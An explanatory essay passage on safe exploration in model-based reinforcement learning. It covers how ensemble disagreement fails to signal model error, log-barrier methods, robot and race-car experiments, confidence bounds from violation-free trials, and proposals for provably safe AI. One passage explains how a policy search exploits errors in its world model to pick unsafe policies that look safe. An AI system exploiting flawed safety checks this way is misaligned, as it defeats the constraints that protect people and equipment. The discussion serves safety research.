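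In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this kind of failure in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted what a camera would see next. Under normal conditions, their disagreement predicted the error one step ahead fairly well, but over long predictions it was little better than chance. Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics during 200 runs. A slippery floor multiplied the error in the block's predicted position by 2.79, while disagreement fell to 0.77 of its former level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 per cent of these runs, less often than its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

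The networks failed together because they had all learned to ignore how the block responded to earlier pushes, which was the only evidence of the new friction. A more diverse ensemble would probably not help. The gap between the prediction and the next camera image did rise, to 2.08 times its former level, but a robot can monitor that gap only after it has acted.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a further weakness in image-based models of the type ActSafe uses, which compress each image into a short list of numbers and predict how the list will change. When predictions started from unfamiliar states, they tended to drift towards familiar ones. Disagreement then fell, although the predictions no longer matched the real motion, and the model could overestimate the reward. By contrast, an ensemble that predicted measured positions and speeds became unstable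 and showed high disagreement, which at least gives a warning. ActSafe builds its ensemble differently from the image-based one tested, so it may not fail in quite the same way.

Disagreement can also rank errors correctly but misstate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published model of a four-legged robot. The model has five networks and reduces the predicted reward where they disagree. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But only 4.6 per cent of errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a calibrated model. One reason is that the program feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every network at each step, so their differences cannot build up. When each network continued from its own predictions, the share rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

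A learner looking for informative places to explore needs the spread only to rank them, but for a safety constraint the size of the spread also matters, because the learner compares a cost plus a spread-based penalty with a fixed budget. Rescaling the spread on held-out data can help, though in Singh's test it corrected the one-standard-deviation figure but not the rarer large errors. A safe learner also has held-out data only from places it has already visited.

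Even the ranking may fail far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 on data from a policy that performed the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. Wendl and colleagues found disagreement reliable in their experiments. However, most of these used measured states instead of images, and all began from a cautious policy, so the learner seldom moved far from its data.

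### Heuristics in place of the worst case

With a Gaussian process, ActSafe's program simulates several runs of each plan and takes the highest cost as the worst case. It draws a new random prediction at every step, which lets errors cancel. If the model's prediction of a position is off by 0.1 per step, always in the same direction, the position is off by 10 after 100 steps, while independent random errors of the same size typically add up to only about 1. The simulated runs can therefore miss the most dangerous case, in which the machine deviates consistently from the model.

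When its observations are images, ActSafe adds a penalty λσ to the cost of each step, as SOOPER does, but both use a weight λ chosen by trial instead of the theoretical one. In Wendl and colleagues' tests on a simulated cart-pole, larger weights kept costs within budget more reliably but earned less reward. An engineer can tune the weight in a simulator, where failures do no damage. But the right weight for a real machine depends on how wrong the model is on that machine, and trying different weights there would itself be unsafe exploration.

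SBSRL's neural-network version estimates each policy's cost separately under five networks and applies the limit to each estimate. Nobody can calculate the chance that one of the networks is close enough to the true dynamics for the theorem to hold, because networks trained on the same data are not random draws from a known distribution. In a simulated cart-pole task, five networks were enough to keep the cost within the limit. Larger ensembles kept it further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

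Optimisation makes all these gaps worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can find and exploit errors in its model. Suppose a model wrongly passes 1 per cent of unsafe policies as safe. A search that considers 10,000 unsafe policies will find about 100 that look safe, and it will choose one of them if that policy has the highest predicted reward.

The search can also break the limit by itself. To prevent this, ActSafe maximises

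J_r(π) + η log(d − J_c(π)),

where J_r(π) is the expected reward, J_c(π) the estimated cost, d the budget and η a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so the search turns back before reaching it. This *log-barrier* method has its own safety proof, which requires a safe starting policy, smooth functions and unbiased estimates of their slopes. As and colleagues cannot formally satisfy the last condition. The method still made a clear difference, since a version of ActSafe with a more common solver had many more unsafe episodes.

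### Experiments on simulated robots

Yarden As and colleagues tested ActSafe on three tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation problems. A robot that sees only camera images has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a robot that touches hazards for 25 steps in every episode still counts as safe.

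The first 200,000 steps (200 full episodes) were a warm-up in which violations did not count. An operator could supervise this phase in a controlled setting, As and colleagues argue, and safety is impractical while a network still has random weights. On a real robot, though, this would be the most dangerous part of learning. After the warm-up, over ten training runs per task, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three other methods but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, the best of the three. In harder versions of the tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe exceeded the budget once.

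Its forerunner, CERL, stayed within the budget throughout the experiments in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024). LAMBDA and CPO, a standard method that learns without a model, both needed about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get within it. The paper nevertheless calls a theoretical guarantee of safe exploration practically impossible in general, because the assumptions of the log-barrier method are hard to satisfy.

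A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another test, As and colleagues trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulated world, then changed the motor's gearing and the floor's damping. ActSafe did not always adapt safely if either the log-barrier method or the penalty for uncertainty was missing.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a cart-pole, a humanoid and a race car, with five runs each. The starting policies came from simulators with deliberately wrong physics. SOOPER met the safety constraint in every task, while competing methods that began with the same policies met it only in some. It also met the constraint when random disturbances changed each action by up to a quarter of its maximum. SOOPER met the constraint and performed almost as well as possible in a version of the cart-pole task that used 64-by-64-pixel images, though its image-processing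 network had already learned from a similar simulated cart-pole.

Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, they prepared five starting models from recorded data and trained five times from each, for 25 runs per task. The average cost stayed within budget in every episode. MBPO, the algorithm that all of this software builds on, exceeded the budget in some tasks.

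### Experiments on a real car

SOOPER and SBSRL have both learned on a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car has to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. Delays in the motors and in the cameras that track the car make it hard to control.

| | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | A policy from a physics simulator | About 25,000 recorded measurements from a safe but mediocre policy |
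| Training runs | 5 | 3, of 75 episodes each |
| Reward | Roughly doubled | Higher than the starting policy's |
| Cost | Within budget | Within budget |

Wendl and colleagues repeated their experiment with a starting policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. Five more runs also stayed within budget.

The SBSRL experiment also tested a less cautious learner. It began with the same data and model but applied the cost limit only to the average of the five networks' estimates, and it had higher costs during training. This is good evidence that imposing the limit on every network helps on a real machine, although there is no theorem for how much it helps.

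In both experiments, the cost of a collision depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counts for more than a light touch. SBSRL sets its budget at 15 to allow minor contact with the tyres, so the car can hit them and still stay within budget.

### What a clean record can show

If a system has a violation rate of p per trial, the chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate after n trials without a violation. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

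| Independent trials without a violation | Highest plausible rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 225 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

SBSRL's three runs on the car contain 225 episodes. If all of them had been independent and free of violations, the violation rate could be at most about 1.3 per cent per episode, averaged over the changing policies. But episodes within a run are not independent, because they share a model and its mistakes. Only the three runs are close to independent, and even they began with the same recorded data. Three runs without a violation are compatible with a 63 per cent chance that the next run contains one.

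It is also uncertain whether every run stayed within its budget, because both papers plot the average cost over the training runs. For example, three runs with costs of 40, 0 and 0 would average 13.3, which is below SBSRL's budget of 15 even though one run exceeded it.

To show that violations happen in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes, an experimenter would need about 3,000 independent episodes without a violation, forty times as many episodes as in one of SBSRL's runs. The result would hold only for the conditions tested, so runs on a dry floor, however many, would not show how often violations happen on a wet one.

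### How laboratories train robots without proofs

Most work on robot learning does not try to prove that exploration is safe. Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues (2022) openly accepted some safety violations during learning in *SAMBA* to avoid needing a safe starting policy or strict assumptions about the dynamics. Laboratories in 2025 and 2026 have mainly relied on three practical measures to limit the damage.

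One approach is to do the dangerous part of learning in simulation. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company Figure trained a walking controller for its humanoid on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties. The controller then ran on real robots without further training. Wendl and colleagues trained some of their starting policies similarly, adding a penalty wherever the varied simulators predicted different next states. Training on varied simulations protects the robot only against variations the engineers included. For the simulated humanoid, friction varied by at most 0.05 in either direction, so a much slipperier floor would lie outside the range.

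Another approach is to let a person take over. Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine (2025), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tasks such as precision assembly while an operator watched and corrected them. The arms reached near-perfect success rates after one to two and a half hours of practice. Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). On some of its hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failure rate. These figures measure failed tasks rather than accidents. A human supervisor is also of limited use with fast machines. If a car receives 60 commands per second, a person who reacts in a quarter of a second is 15 commands late.

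Developers also fine-tune cautiously by first training a policy on recorded data, with penalties for entering states with little data, and only then letting it practise on the machine. The four-legged robot model that Singh examined is used in the first stage, and SBSRL's car went through both. The penalties usually depend on disagreement between networks, so they can fail in the same ways as other methods that rely on it.

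These measures work well enough for many robots because they are small or slow and people can keep their distance. But the measures don't come with a stated limit on the risk or a list of the conditions under which that limit holds.

### Guarantees for broader AI systems

Some researchers want to extend model-based guarantees to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes three components: a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In safe exploration, these correspond to the set of plausible dynamics, the constraint and the safety proof. Wendl and colleagues cite the proposal to support their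 view that a learner must not risk catastrophic actions.

The strongest reason to want such proofs is that testing cannot rule out rare disasters. Showing experimentally that disasters occur in fewer than one trial in a million would take about three million independent trials without a disaster. A proof covers every case the world model allows, and its premises are explicit, so other people can check and dispute them. The world model can also be incomplete. For example, a controller can be provably safe even if its designer knows an actuator's strength only within limits.

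Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Dickson argues that for most of the dangers people fear from advanced AI, an adequate model would be too complex to build, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use it.

Experience with robots supports much of this objection. Even for a pendulum, the designer has to assume a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant that safe data cannot verify. For an AI system that writes software or advises people, the state would include computer networks, institutions and what people believe. No physical law limits how sharply a single message can change those. A cautious modeller could allow for every plausible reaction, but then the verifier might approve almost no actions, just as a learner with no knowledge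 of the dynamics cannot certify even its first action. With a learned world model, the verifier might approve more, but Khan and Šiljak's networks missed a change as simple as a slippery floor.

Better tools for finding proofs would not solve this problem, because it lies in the proofs' premises. The proposal is therefore most convincing for AI systems that have a narrow task and whose effects engineers can already model, such as a system that runs a chemical plant or a power grid within fixed limits. It is much less convincing for a general assistant, whose effects depend mainly on what people do with its answers.
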